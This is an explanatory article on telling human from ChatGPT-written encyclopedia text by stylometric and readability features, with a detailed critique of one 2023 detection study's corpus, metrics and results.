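# Telling human from ChatGPT-written encyclopedia text by style and readability

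## The features, the formulas and the classifiers

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released to the public in November 2022. It can write an article on Vienna or photosynthesis in a few seconds. Within months of its release, researchers were testing whether a computer can tell such an article from a person's by counting surface features, such as sentence length, syllables per word and how soon a word is repeated. A program can count these features without judging what the text means or whether it is true. Measuring writing style this way is called stylometry, which scholars first used to identify authors.

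Mindner, Schlippe and Schaaff (2023), in *Classification of Human- and AI-Generated Texts*, begin with the concern that students can have a chatbot write an essay or a whole thesis, and teachers have no ready way of knowing. They also raise concerns about plagiarism, fake news and spam, and point out that a language model's prose often sounds reliable although it comes from word probabilities. This can mislead readers of encyclopedia-style text, who tend to take a neutral, confident tone as a sign that somebody checked the facts. Encyclopedia articles also suit experiments, because Wikipedia covers almost any topic and a chatbot can write about the same ones. For the human-written texts, Mindner and colleagues used only articles from before November 2022, to exclude ChatGPT text. This cut-off has to apply to the version of the article, not its creation date, since an article started in 2010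 may contain a chatbot-written paragraph added last year.

Counting words and letters to identify authors is an old method. Mendenhall (1887), in *The Characteristic Curves of Composition*, sorted the words of Dickens, Thackeray and John Stuart Mill by number of letters, in the hope that every author had a curve as fixed as the spectrum of a chemical element. Average word length alone was too crude a measure, since two successive thousand-word stretches of *Vanity Fair* averaged 4.507 and 4.508 letters per word but had plainly different distributions. In the best-known success, *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, Mosteller and Wallace (1963) concluded that James Madison, not Alexander Hamilton, wrote the twelve disputed *Federalist* papers, essays of 1787–88 in support of the US Constitution. Average sentence length didn't distinguish the two men, at 34.55 words for Hamilton and 34.59 for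 Madison, but the word "upon" did, because Hamilton used it about three times in a thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand. They thought words like "war" were dangerous to rely on, because their rate depends on the topic. The same problem applies to encyclopedias, where an article on a battle and an article on an enzyme will differ in most counts whoever wrote them.

### What a program counts

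Document features are the simplest group: counts and averages of words, sentences, paragraphs and punctuation marks. The 37 features that Mindner and colleagues tested include the mean number of words per sentence and per paragraph, and the standard deviation of each, which measures how far individual sentences or paragraphs stray from the mean. Sentences of 20, 20 and 20 words have the same mean as sentences of 5, 15 and 40, but a different standard deviation. Other features cover quotation marks, capitals and personal pronouns. Some of these are rates and some are raw totals. A raw total of commas mostly measures how long the text is, so a detector that relies on totals may be distinguishing little more than the shorter length of the chatbot's texts.

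Word length can be measured in letters, in syllables, or as the share of long words. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) uses fourteen features and counts a word as long if it has more than six letters. It measures punctuation as a share of all characters, using a standard set of 32 keyboard marks. That set includes the hyphen and the straight quotation mark but not the long dash or the curly quotation mark, so two texts that look very different to a reader can get similar scores.

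To measure errors, Mindner and colleagues ran each text through LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, and counted the spelling and grammar mistakes it flagged. They also counted double spaces. Both counts can include more than the writer's carelessness, because a checker is likely to wrongly flag the rare surnames and foreign place names common in encyclopedias, and a double space may come from copying the text. Another group of features consists of matches against a list: stop words such as "the" and "of", discourse markers such as "however" and "moreover", and repetitions of the article's title.

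Three measures deal with vocabulary, and their names invite confusion.

Lexical diversity is variety of vocabulary. The usual measure is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the number of all words. Lexical density is the share of words that carry content, like "river", as opposed to words such as "the". Word entropy measures, in bits, how evenly a text spreads its use over its different words. If p(w) is the share of the text that the word w takes up, then

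entropy = −Σ p(w) × log₂ p(w)

where the sum runs over all the different words. Eight different words with one appearance each give 3 bits. A text that repeats a single word gives 0. Shan and colleagues add a cousin of entropy, burstiness, which divides the standard deviation of the word counts by their mean and so rises when a few words dominate.

The type-token ratio has a well-known defect. It falls as a text gets longer, even if the style stays the same. The fall is already visible over three short sentences: "The city lies on the river. The river divides the city. The old part of the city is on the north bank of the river."

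| Text so far | All words | Different words | Type-token ratio | Word entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 2.25 |
| First two | 11 | 6 | 0.55 | 2.37 |
| All three | 25 | 12 | 0.48 | 3.14 |

The type-token ratio falls as a text gets longer, because fewer of the added words are new. Most sentences repeat "the", and an article about a city on a river keeps repeating "city" and "river". Entropy rises with length because the text is spread over more different words. If a 250-word chatbot article is compared with a 600-word Wikipedia article, the difference in length therefore raises the chatbot's type-token ratio relative to Wikipedia's, regardless of style. Cutting both articles to the same length removes this problem. Since length pushes the two measures in opposite directions, it is unlikely to be the only explanation if machine text scores higher on both.

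Shan and colleagues knew of the problem and tried to balance their Wikipedia sample by taking half of the articles from those with short prompts and half from those with long ones, with the cutoff at 107 characters. This looks like a weak control because, judging by the example they print, the prompt is a fixed request plus the article's title, so the split mostly separates short titles from long ones. They also report that diversity and entropy stay among the most important features under separate controls for length, which is better evidence.

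Small differences in counting can also change these numbers. In the first sentence above, three of the six words are content words, so the lexical density is 0.50. Shan and colleagues include punctuation marks in the total, so the full stop lowers the density to 0.43.

Many detectors use perplexity alongside these features. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so predictable text has low perplexity. It is not a surface feature, because computing it requires a language model.

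### The readability formulas

A readability index is a formula that estimates how hard a text is to read, from sentence length and word length or syllables. The first such formulas, in the 1920s, were for American schools, where the worry was that science textbooks had too many technical words. They relied on lists of common words. Flesch, in *How to Write Plain English*, recalls that list-based formulas got nowhere with adult reading matter, which led to a formula in the early 1940s that used the length of words instead:

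Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier text. In Flesch's table, scores of 60 to 70 suit the eighth and ninth grades of an American school, scores of 50 to 60 suit the last three years of high school, and scores of 30 to 50 suit college. *Time* magazine averaged 52 and the *Harvard Law Review* 32. The scale nominally runs from 0 to 100, but the formula can produce scores outside that range. The US tax code, for example, scored minus 6.

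The second formula came from the US Navy, which had manuals that its sailors could not follow. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, gave 531 enlisted personnel a standard reading test and then passages from training manuals, eighteen in all, with every fifth word missing. Each person filled the gaps in nine of them. A passage belonged to a given school grade if half of the people who read at that grade could restore at least 35 percent of the missing words. The researchers then fitted Flesch's two ingredients to those grades, and got

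Grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

This is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, and here high means hard.

The third common index, Gunning fog, also gives a school grade:

Fog = 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

A passage of 100 words and 160 syllables in 5 sentences has 20 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word, which gives a Reading Ease of 51.2 and a grade of 11.1. Dividing the same 100 words into 4 sentences lowers Reading Ease to 46.1 and raises the grade to 13.0. Removing one full stop therefore moves the passage from high school to college level without changing any words. If 15 of the words have three or more syllables, the same change raises fog from 14 to 16.

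Flesch thought writers could use his formula to revise their text, and told those who wanted a higher score to break up their long sentences. Kincaid and colleagues were more wary, noting that splitting sentences is fairly simple, whereas word length is much harder to manipulate mechanically. Changing the punctuation of a chatbot's article to split its sentences therefore also changes the readability score a detector uses.

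The two Flesch formulas both use average words per sentence and average syllables per word, but they weigh them differently. Adding one word per sentence lowers Reading Ease as much as adding 0.012 syllables per word. In the grade formula, the equivalent is 0.033 syllables per word, so sentence length counts nearly three times as much relative to word length. The formulas can therefore disagree about which of two texts is harder. A passage with 25 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word has a Reading Ease of 46.1 and a grade level of 13.0. One with 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word scores 42.7 and 12.3, which makes it harder by Reading Ease but easier by grade level. A finding that chatbot text is "less readable" than Wikipedia may thus depend on which formula the researchers chose, and the two averages are more informative than either score.

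The readability indices are largely redundant once a classifier has sentence length and word length. Shan and colleagues started with 26 candidate features and removed those that overlapped with others or contributed little. They dropped both Flesch measures but kept Gunning fog and one other readability index.

Counting conventions also cause trouble. Flesch says to skip headings and count any figure as a one-syllable word, so "1848" counts as one syllable even though it has five when read aloud. That makes a history article full of dates look easier. *The Fog Index*, a guide in the archive of the Archaeology Data Service, excludes capitalized words, compounds such as "bookkeeper", and words ending in -es or -ed from the count of hard words. The definition in Shan and colleagues lists no such exceptions, so "Constantinople" counts as a hard word under it. Index values from two studies can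 only be compared safely if both used the same software.

These scores may not measure how difficult an encyclopedia article is. Kincaid and colleagues describe their formulas as specifically for Navy use, and put the accuracy of readability formulas in general at about one grade level. An article on cell division is very different from the text on welding that a sailor might read. But this hardly matters for detection. A feature can be useful without measuring difficulty, as long as its values differ between human and ChatGPT text and continue to differ in texts the researchers have not yet collected.

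### From features to a verdict

A classifier is a program that uses a text's features to label it, here as human or machine. It learns its rule from training texts whose origin is known, and researchers then test it on other texts. Mosteller and Wallace already worked this way. They scored each paper by a weighted sum of word rates, chose the words and weights using about half of the papers of known authorship, and checked the result on the other half. They insisted on this check because the few variables that look best in a large pool may do worse on new texts.

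Logistic regression is the same weighted sum with one step added. In the version that Shan and colleagues use,

p = σ(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₄x₁₄), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Each x is a feature on a common scale, each β is a weight learned in training, and σ converts the sum into a probability. Suppose the weight on lexical diversity is 1.5, the constant β₀ is zero, and a text is one standard deviation above average on diversity and average on every other feature. The sum is then 1.5, and the probability of machine authorship is 0.82. Much of the method's appeal is that anyone can read the weights. Its drawback is that increasing a given feature either always raises the probability of machine authorship or always lowers it.

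A random forest combines the verdicts of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests leading to a verdict. For example, a tree might test whether the sentences average more than 22 words and, if they do, whether the text has any quotation marks. A single tree tends to fit the quirks of its training texts, so each tree in the forest is trained on its own random sample of the texts, with a random selection of features available at each test, and the forest classifies a text by majority vote.

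Boosting builds decision trees one after another. Each new tree, usually a small one, fits the errors left by the earlier trees, and the final score is the sum over all of them. XGBoost is a widely used program for boosting trees. Mindner and colleagues compare XGBoost with a random forest and a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network that passes the features through successive layers of weighted sums.

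Trees can exploit patterns that logistic regression misses. If chatbot articles all average between 17 and 22 words per sentence while human articles scatter evenly on both sides of that band, two tests in a tree will isolate the band. Logistic regression can't do this with sentence length alone because it gives that feature a single weight. Mendenhall's lesson about averages applies here too. But a flexible classifier trained on only a couple of hundred texts is more prone to learning chance patterns, so the more powerful method is not always more accurate.

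### Scoring a detector

Suppose a detector judges 100 human articles and 100 AI-generated ones, that is, articles that a model wrote from a title or prompt alone. It flags 90 of the machine articles and 5 of the human ones. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, here 185 out of 200, or 92.5 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of human texts that the detector wrongly calls machine-written, here 5 percent. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that really are machine-written (90 of 95), with recall, the share of machine texts that the detector catches (90 of 100):

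F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which comes to 92.3 percent.

F1 does not count the human texts that the detector correctly identifies. A program that flags every text would have an accuracy of 50 percent on this sample and an F1 of 67 percent, so a detector with an F1 in the sixties may be unable to tell human from machine text. A more serious problem is that experiments usually use equal numbers of human and machine texts, while an encyclopedia may not contain equal numbers. Here is the same detector on 1,000 articles, of which only 20 are machine-written.

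| | 100 human, 100 machine | 980 human, 20 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Machine texts flagged | 90 | 18 |
| Human texts flagged | 5 | 49 |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 94.9% |
| Precision | 94.7% | 26.9% |
| F1 | 92.3% | 41.4% |

Accuracy has gone up, but nearly three out of four texts flagged as ChatGPT-written are now human-written. The false-positive rate is 5 percent in both columns, so it is the first figure to look for when users plan to act on a detector's results.

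All of these depend on the threshold, the score above which the detector flags a text. AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate, doesn't require choosing a threshold because it covers all of them. It equals the chance that a random machine text gets a higher score than a random human text. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. But AUC includes many thresholds that nobody would use, and Shan and colleagues sensibly also report how many machine texts a detector catches when the false-positive rate is held at 5 percent.

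Permutation importance measures how much a classifier relies on one feature. The usual procedure is to shuffle that feature's values among the test texts and see how far accuracy falls. Shan and colleagues instead shuffle the values in the training data and retrain the classifier, ten times for each run. This measures something slightly different, because the retrained classifier can rely more on other features. If Reading Ease and grade level are both in the set, for example, shuffling one may barely reduce accuracy because the classifier can still use the other. A feature may therefore have low importance even when human and machine texts differ on it.

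Cross-validation means repeating the split into training and test texts several times and averaging the results. Mindner and colleagues did this five times, dividing their corpus at random, and don't mention grouping texts by title. Grouped cross-validation keeps all texts on one title on the same side of each split. With a random split, a classifier can train on a Wikipedia article on Vienna and be tested on a chatbot's article on Vienna, which shares names, long words and subject matter with it. An AI-rephrased article, which is human text that a model has reworded, shares much more with the original.

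This can raise or lower the score. If the training data contain only the human article on Vienna, a classifier that has memorized its vocabulary will tend to mislabel the chatbot's version as human. If the training data contain four chatbot versions and the test data contain a fifth, memorizing the vocabulary helps the classifier label the fifth correctly. The direction of the error depends on how many versions of each title the corpus has, and a random split provides no way to measure the error's size.

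## Thirty-seven features tested on ten school subjects

Most of the 37 features that Mindner and colleagues tested in August 2023 came from work only a few months old. Ten were new, and other researchers had tried most of the other 27 on answers to questions, restaurant reviews, tweets and Japanese psychology papers. It was not obvious that these features would also work on an encyclopedia.

Perplexity and sentiment came from two studies of January 2023. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, collected human and ChatGPT answers to about 24,000 English questions. They computed perplexity with GPT-2, an older OpenAI model that anyone can download, and found ChatGPT's answers more predictable than the human ones. The collection included 842 explanations of concepts from Wikipedia, each paired with ChatGPT's explanation of the same concept. Volunteers who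 often used ChatGPT recognized 81 percent of its texts overall when they saw one text at a time, but only 61 percent of the Wikipedia-style ones, on a sample of about thirty. The human explanations contained 15,859 different words and ChatGPT's 9,741, although their average lengths were similar (229 and 208 words).

Mitrović, Andreoletti and Ayoub (2023), in *ChatGPT or Human?*, used restaurant reviews, most of them very short. ChatGPT wrote 395 reviews from scratch and reworded 1,000 human ones. A small language model they trained for the task distinguished human reviews from those written from scratch with 98 percent accuracy, but from the reworded ones with only 79 percent. A simple perplexity cut-off achieved 84 and 69 percent, respectively. Mindner and colleagues later got the same two figures, 98 and 79 percent, on much longer texts.

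*Stylometric Detection of AI-Generated Text in Twitter Timelines* (Kumarage, Garland and colleagues, 2023) was the main source of the document features. The study tried to detect when a language model takes over a hijacked Twitter account. XGBoost with surface features alone was 77 percent accurate on single tweets and 96 percent accurate on runs of twenty. Punctuation and the counts of words, sentences and paragraphs mattered most. Readability and vocabulary mattered least, perhaps because tweets are too short to measure them well. The researchers joined tweets with line breaks, so a program that counts paragraphs would in effect be counting tweets. The machine-written tweets came from GPT-2 and a similar model, not ChatGPT.

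The case for readability rested on Shijaku and Canhasi's study of essays, in which readability features were among the top five. Schaaff, Schlippe and Mindner's follow-up paper, *Classification of Human- and AI-Generated Texts for English, French, German, and Spanish* (2023), reports that the essay study reached 98 percent accuracy using XGBoost with word weights and handcrafted features. *AI vs. Human* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fitted a logistic regression to scientific abstracts and reached an F1 of 0.97 with writing-style features, but Flesch Reading Ease made no significant contribution. The style features included perplexity, so the F1 doesn't measure surface features alone.

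The highest score came from a Japanese study, Zaitsu and Jin's (2023) *Distinguishing ChatGPT(-3.5, -4)-generated and human-written papers*. They took 72 passages from psychology papers and had two versions of ChatGPT write sections of papers with the same titles. A random forest classified all 216 texts correctly in leave-one-out testing, which trains the program on every text but one and tests it on that one. Its average accuracy was 96.3 percent in ten-fold cross-validation, which they ran as a side check. Their features, such as the rate of function words and the position of commas, depend little on the topic. All the texts had about 1,000 characters, so a classifier couldn't tell them apart by length alone, a control that Mindner and colleagues' study lacked.

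Borrowing features from other kinds of text was also risky. In a later study, *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025), one combination of features mainly separated human from ChatGPT essays, and a different combination separated the Wikipedia entries.

### The corpus and the eight groups

Mindner and colleagues chose ten school subjects (biology, chemistry, geography, history, IT, music, politics, religion, sports and visual arts) with ten titles in each, and took an excerpt from the Wikipedia article on every title. ChatGPT then produced four more texts per title. One prompt asked only for a text on the topic, and another asked for it "in a way a human would do it". The other two asked ChatGPT to rephrase the Wikipedia excerpt, with and without that phrase. Each experiment used 200 of the resulting 500 texts, the 100 human excerpts and one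 set of 100 from ChatGPT.

In the paper's example, ChatGPT described Vienna as a city "rich in history, culture, and entertainment" when given the plain prompt, and as a "beautiful and historic city" with "stunning architecture" when given the human-style prompt. Both descriptions sound more like a travel brochure than an encyclopedia. The rephrased versions stay much closer to Wikipedia's opening sentences and repeat most of the same facts.

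Adding up the published totals for the ten subjects and dividing gives these averages:

| | Human excerpt | Generated, plain prompt | Generated, human-style | Rephrased, plain prompt | Rephrased, human-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per text | 383 | 277 | 248 | 246 | 206 |
| Paragraphs per text | 4.2 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Words per paragraph | 92 | 50 | 50 | 97 | 90 |
| Words per sentence | 22.1 | 19.4 | 19.5 | 21.7 | 19.8 |

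The document group is the largest of the eight, with twenty features. Eight of these are raw totals, such as the number of words or punctuation marks, and four measure paragraph size, so twelve depend directly on the length of the text or its division into paragraphs. The type-token ratio (the share of different words) depends on length indirectly. Four of the five features in the list lookup group are also raw totals (stop words, special characters, discourse markers and repetitions of the title).

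The perplexity group consists of the average and the highest perplexity among a text's sentences, which the researchers computed with GPT-2. The semantic group contains scores for how positive or negative a text is and how subjective it is, both from TextBlob, a free language-processing library. The readability group contains the two Flesch formulas, and the error-based group contains the number of flagged mistakes and the number of multiple spaces.

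For the AI feedback group, they asked ChatGPT whether it had written the text and scored its answer 2 for yes, 1 for unsure and 0 for no. ChatGPT had no access to its other conversations, so its answer was at best a guess based on the text.

The text vector group has three features, which together contain hundreds of numbers. The first is a list of 500 TF-IDF weights for single words and pairs of adjacent words. A word's weight is its share of the text multiplied by log(N/n), where N is the number of texts and n is the number that contain the word. "Photosynthesis" therefore gets a high weight in an article about photosynthesis, while a word that occurs in every text gets zero. The second feature uses Sentence-BERT, a neural network that turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. The feature is the average of these lists over the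 text. The third is the average distance between the text's sentences, which should be smaller in a repetitive text. These are not strictly surface features, because a text's topic strongly affects them.

### The results

The researchers ran XGBoost, a random forest and a multilayer perceptron on each group, and tested several groups with and without their new features. The table shows each group's best accuracy, in percent, on the four tasks. The last row shows GPTZero, a popular commercial detector that relies on perplexity and how much the writing varies.

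| Feature group | Generated, plain prompt | Generated, human-style | Rephrased, plain prompt | Rephrased, human-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 97 | 93 | 75 | 77 |
| Text vector | 95 | 97 | 79 | 80 |
| Perplexity | 87 | 85 | 56 | 66 |
| List lookup | 84 | 83 | 73 | 76 |
| Semantic | 75 | 76 | 66 | 64 |
| Readability | 63 | 65 | 54 | 67 |
| AI feedback | 62 | 66 | 52 | 58 |
| Error-based | 56 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
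| All features | 98 | 95 | 79 | 82 |
| GPTZero | 76 | 79 | 43 | 52 |

On generated text, the document features, which are plain counts, got 97 percent without a language model or any information about which words the text used. Adding the other seven groups raised this by one point. Readability, which was useful in the essay study, reached only 63 percent here. This is not very surprising, because the Flesch formulas use only sentence length and syllables per word, and the sentence lengths in this corpus are close (22 words against 19).

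Some individual features differed clearly. Perplexity was around 25 for many generated texts and closer to 50 for human ones. More than 80 percent of generated texts had no quotation marks, as did more than 60 percent of the rephrased ones. Over a fifth of the human excerpts had exactly one quotation mark, even though quotation marks normally come in pairs. The program may have missed some curly marks, or some excerpts may have ended in the middle of a quotation.

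ChatGPT's texts also scored as more subjective than Wikipedia's. Adding the subjectivity score to the semantic group raised the group's best result from 66 to 75 percent. Guo and colleagues had reported that ChatGPT tended to be objective and people opinionated, but their human writers were mostly answering questions on the internet. ChatGPT sounds enthusiastic next to Wikipedia's editors, who write in a much flatter tone than forum users.

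Instructing ChatGPT to write as a human would made little difference to detection in Mindner and colleagues' results, although their abstract says it makes detection harder. The best accuracy on generated text was 98 percent with the plain prompt and 97 percent with the human-style one. On rephrased text, scores were slightly higher with the human-style prompt, at 82 against 79. This may be because the instruction made ChatGPT's texts shorter on average but left their paragraphs at about 50 words, so they were no closer to Wikipedia's in layout and further from them in length.

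GPTZero did worse than most of the researchers' own classifiers on generated text, and had a lower F1 than all of them on rephrased text. The researchers stress a relative improvement of 183.8 percent in F1 over GPTZero on rephrased text (78.9 against 27.8). But their classifiers had trained on this corpus and GPTZero hadn't, so the comparison favored their classifiers.

The GPTZero figures are more interesting for what they imply about false positives, which Mindner and colleagues don't report. On generated text its accuracy was 76 percent and its F1 78.9. If the test had 100 human and 100 machine texts, an accuracy of 76 percent means 48 errors, and F1 is then

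2 × caught / (2 × caught + 48) = 0.789

which gives about 90 machine texts caught. It therefore missed about 10, and the other 38 errors must be human excerpts that it wrongly flagged. This is approximate, because the published figures may be averages over several test sets, but a false-positive rate anywhere near 38 percent would make the tool useless for checking an encyclopedia. On rephrased text the accuracy was below 50 percent. With equal numbers of both kinds, this means that GPTZero flagged a larger share of the Wikipedia originals than of ChatGPT's rewordings.

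Ma and colleagues saw something similar when they tested Wikipedia-style descriptions of concepts, 25 by humans and 25 by ChatGPT. A cut-off on perplexity caught all 25 machine texts but also flagged 10 of the 25 human ones. On scientific abstracts, the same method wrongly flagged only about 7 percent. Encyclopedia prose is probably quite predictable whoever writes it. Mindner and colleagues still got 87 percent from perplexity, so the measure can work on Wikipedia text if the classifier learns its cut-off from such text.

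### Why rephrased text was harder

Accuracy with the document features fell from 97 to 75 percent when ChatGPT rephrased the excerpts instead of writing its own articles. The most likely explanation is paragraph length. Wikipedia's paragraphs averaged 92 words and those of the generated texts 50, and the gap appears in all ten subjects. A classifier could therefore identify many generated texts by their short paragraphs. This doesn't work on the rephrased texts, which averaged 97 words per paragraph, almost the same as the originals.

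This is an inference from the published totals. Mindner and colleagues do not report which document features their classifiers relied on, or how the classifiers perform without the paragraph features. The totals also give only averages. If paragraph length varies widely between excerpts, any cut-off will misclassify many of them, and the classifiers must have relied more on other features. One could test the explanation by removing all paragraph breaks, cutting every text to the same number of words and retraining the classifiers. If the document features still reached 90 percent or more on generated text, the explanation would be wrong, or at least much less important than it seems.

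The rephrased texts still differed somewhat from the human ones in layout, which may be why the document features did better than chance. ChatGPT turned 415 human paragraphs into 255 and cut the number of words by 36 percent. With the human-style prompt, it cut the number of words by 46 percent, and the document features did slightly better, at 77 percent. Rephrased texts in this corpus are thus typically shorter and have fewer paragraphs, which a classifier can learn from totals alone. The stop word count in the list lookup group would also reflect the shorter length.

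The researchers chose how much of each Wikipedia article to use, and longer or shorter excerpts would have changed every raw total. If they had taken about 277 words from each article, total word count would have helped a classifier very little in identifying generated text. Paragraph length, by contrast, reflects how Wikipedia's editors write and how ChatGPT responds to a bare request, but it isn't a fixed trait of ChatGPT. In *Distinguishing Chatbot from Human*, Godghase, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the heading and length of each of some 785,000 paragraphs from wikiHow, a site of how-to guides, and asked for a paragraph to match. The machine paragraphs averaged 82 words, against 69 for the human ones. A classifier that had learned from Mindner's corpus to associate short paragraphs with ChatGPT would misclassify much of this material.

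Layout cannot explain the whole drop. The reviews Mitrović and colleagues used were too short for paragraphs to matter, and accuracy still fell from 98 to 79 percent when ChatGPT reworded human text. In Mindner's corpus, the score for perplexity, which does not depend on paragraph breaks, fell from 87 to 56 percent. A rephrased text keeps names, facts and often whole phrases from the human original, and these are harder for a language model to predict than the general statements ChatGPT produces from a title. Layout probably explains much of the drop in the score for document features, and the wording kept from the original explains the drop for perplexity.

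Text vectors performed best on rephrased text, at 79 percent, and the full set of features did no better. These vectors can capture ChatGPT's preference for certain words even when sentence and paragraph lengths match. But they beat the document features by only four points, too small a difference to rely on in an experiment of this size. Later work on edited text used more models and documents and produced more detailed results.

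### How much the 98 percent is worth

Each task had 200 texts, and each of the five rounds of testing used 10 percent of them, or 20 texts, for a total of 100 decisions. An accuracy of 98 percent therefore means two mistakes. The published accuracies are all whole percentages, which is consistent with 100 decisions per task.

With so few decisions, the true accuracy could differ noticeably from the measured one. The 95 percent interval, the range of true accuracies reasonably compatible with a result, is about 93 to 99 percent for 98 correct out of 100 and about 70 to 86 percent for 79. For the readability group's 63 it is about 53 to 72 percent, and for its 54 on rephrased text about 44 to 63 percent, which includes pure guessing. The drop from generated to rephrased text is far too large to be chance, but the order of the stronger groups is uncertain, and so is whether the new features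 help. Adding them to the other features raised the best accuracy on plain generated text from 97 to 98 percent, one more correct decision, and lowered it on plain rephrased text from 79 to 77 percent.

These intervals are probably too narrow. They are calculated as if the 100 decisions were independent, but if the researchers drew a fresh random test set in each round, some texts may have appeared more than once. The headline figures are also the highest of the 42 accuracies reported for each task, which come from three classifiers and fourteen sets of features. On plain generated text, accuracy with the document features ranged from 90 to 97 percent, depending on the classifier and on whether the new features were included. With all 37 features, the random forest scored 98 percent and the multilayer perceptron 87. Someone who had to choose a classifier before seeing the test results should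 expect accuracy a little below the top score.

The multilayer perceptron probably did poorly because the training sets were small, with only 160 texts and more than 500 numbers describing each one. With the document features alone, it was the best of the three. A random forest handles many irrelevant features better because each test in a tree uses only one feature.

The random split creates a separate problem, because about 80 percent of test texts have their counterpart on the same title in the training set. Mitrović and colleagues had noted this problem with reworded reviews but deliberately left it in place, since they expected reworded text to be harder to detect anyway. In Mindner's corpus, it may have lowered the scores rather than raised them. Each task has one human and one machine text per title, so the counterpart in the training set always has the opposite label, and memorized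 topic words point to the wrong answer. This should hurt text vectors most and document features hardly at all. The 79 percent for text vectors on rephrased text might therefore be an underestimate, but only a test that keeps both texts on a title in the same set, as in a later experiment on Wikipedia summaries, could show by how much.

A more basic limit is that all the machine text came from ChatGPT in 2023 and a handful of prompts. A classifier with 98 percent accuracy on this corpus has learned to separate these Wikipedia excerpts from ChatGPT's replies to one particular sentence. Asking ChatGPT for 400 words in four paragraphs would have removed two of the most visible differences.

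### Impossible grades and doubtful errors

The readability results contain what looks like a labeling mistake. Mindner and colleagues plot the Flesch-Kincaid grade level of their texts and report that many generated texts are at a level between 50 and 60, although grade 13 is already college level. Generated texts averaged 19.4 words per sentence. To reach grade 50 at that length, they would need

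(50 + 15.59 − 0.39 × 19.4) / 11.8 ≈ 4.9 syllables per word

and no ordinary English prose comes close to this. With a more realistic 1.7 syllables per word, the sentences would have to average about 117 words.

The same numbers make sense as Reading Ease scores. With 19.4 words per sentence, a Reading Ease between 50 and 60 requires 1.5 to 1.6 syllables per word, which is normal. The researchers' feature list also gives the range of the grade level as 0 to 100, the nominal range of Reading Ease, and Schaaff and colleagues repeat that range in the follow-up. The plot probably shows Reading Ease under the wrong name.

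If so, the finding changes direction, because a high number means difficult text only on the grade scale. A reader who trusts the label will conclude that ChatGPT's articles were harder than Wikipedia's, when the plot may show that many of them were fairly easy. A wrong label wouldn't change the accuracy of the readability group, because a classifier works equally well with a reversed scale. Accuracy would be affected only if the program had computed the same score twice, leaving the group with one feature instead of two.

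Mindner and colleagues introduced the error-based group of features because LanguageTool found more spelling and grammar mistakes in the human texts than in either kind of machine text. This difference doesn't establish that only people make such mistakes, because the human texts are excerpts from Wikipedia articles, which other editors have usually had a chance to correct, and the researchers do not say what the flagged mistakes were.

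Part of the difference must come from length, because the feature is the total number of errors, and the human excerpts are 38 percent longer than the generated texts and 56 percent longer than the rephrased ones. If LanguageTool flagged one word in a hundred in every text, the average human excerpt would have 3.8 errors, the average generated text 2.8 and the average rephrased text 2.5. Dividing the number of errors by the number of words would have removed this effect.

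The rest may have more to do with encyclopedias than with careless writing. A spell checker is likely to flag rare surnames and place names, as well as many names of species, chemical compounds and works in other languages. Many articles also give a name in its original script or add its pronunciation in phonetic symbols. British spellings count as mistakes if the checker is set to American English. Copying from a web page can leave footnote numbers in square brackets, or a missing space where a link or formula used to be. The articles ChatGPT writes from only a title contain fewer specific names and no footnote markers, so the checker has less to flag.

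The rephrased texts offer a weak test of these explanations. A rephrased article on a composer still has to name the composer, so if names were the main cause, error counts should separate human from rephrased text less well than human from generated text. Instead, accuracy was higher for rephrased text, at 62 percent, than for generated text, at 56 percent. Leftover formatting fits this result better, since ChatGPT would normally drop footnote markers and phonetic symbols when it rewrites a passage. Length also fits better, because the rephrased texts are shorter. But the six-point difference could easily be chance, and a list of the words that LanguageTool flagged would be a much more reliable test.

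In this corpus, many flagged errors are fairly good evidence that a human wrote the text, but a text with few errors could be by either a human or ChatGPT. On human-style generated text, the error-based group of features had an accuracy of 62 percent and an F1 of 71.7. By the same arithmetic as for GPTZero, the classifier caught about 96 percent of the machine texts but also misclassified about 72 percent of the human ones. Most Wikipedia excerpts evidently had too few errors for the classifier to tell them from ChatGPT's.

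## The same corpus by subject and by language

Mindner and colleagues published text counts for each of their ten school subjects but no accuracy by subject, so it is unknown whether their classifiers did better on history than on biology. The corpus is also too small for a reliable comparison. Each task has about 100 test decisions, or about ten per subject, so one mistake would change a subject's accuracy by about ten points. Reliably distinguishing 90 percent accuracy from 80 percent takes about 200 texts per subject.

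The counts do give an idea of what a detector would face. Dividing the number of words in each subject by the number of sentences and of paragraphs gives these averages for the Wikipedia excerpts and for the articles ChatGPT generated from the plain prompt:

| Subject | Words per sentence, human | Words per sentence, generated | Words per paragraph, human | Words per paragraph, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
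| Biology | 19.9 | 18.0 | 85 | 46 |
| Chemistry | 21.5 | 19.2 | 82 | 48 |
| Geography | 20.3 | 18.0 | 97 | 50 |
| History | 24.2 | 20.4 | 106 | 49 |
| IT | 20.7 | 20.3 | 73 | 51 |
| Music | 21.9 | 17.5 | 107 | 51 |
| Politics | 25.0 | 21.9 | 100 | 51 |
| Religion | 22.2 | 19.4 | 95 | 53 |
| Sports | 23.0 | 20.3 | 92 | 49 |
| Visual arts | 21.5 | 19.8 | 88 | 50 |

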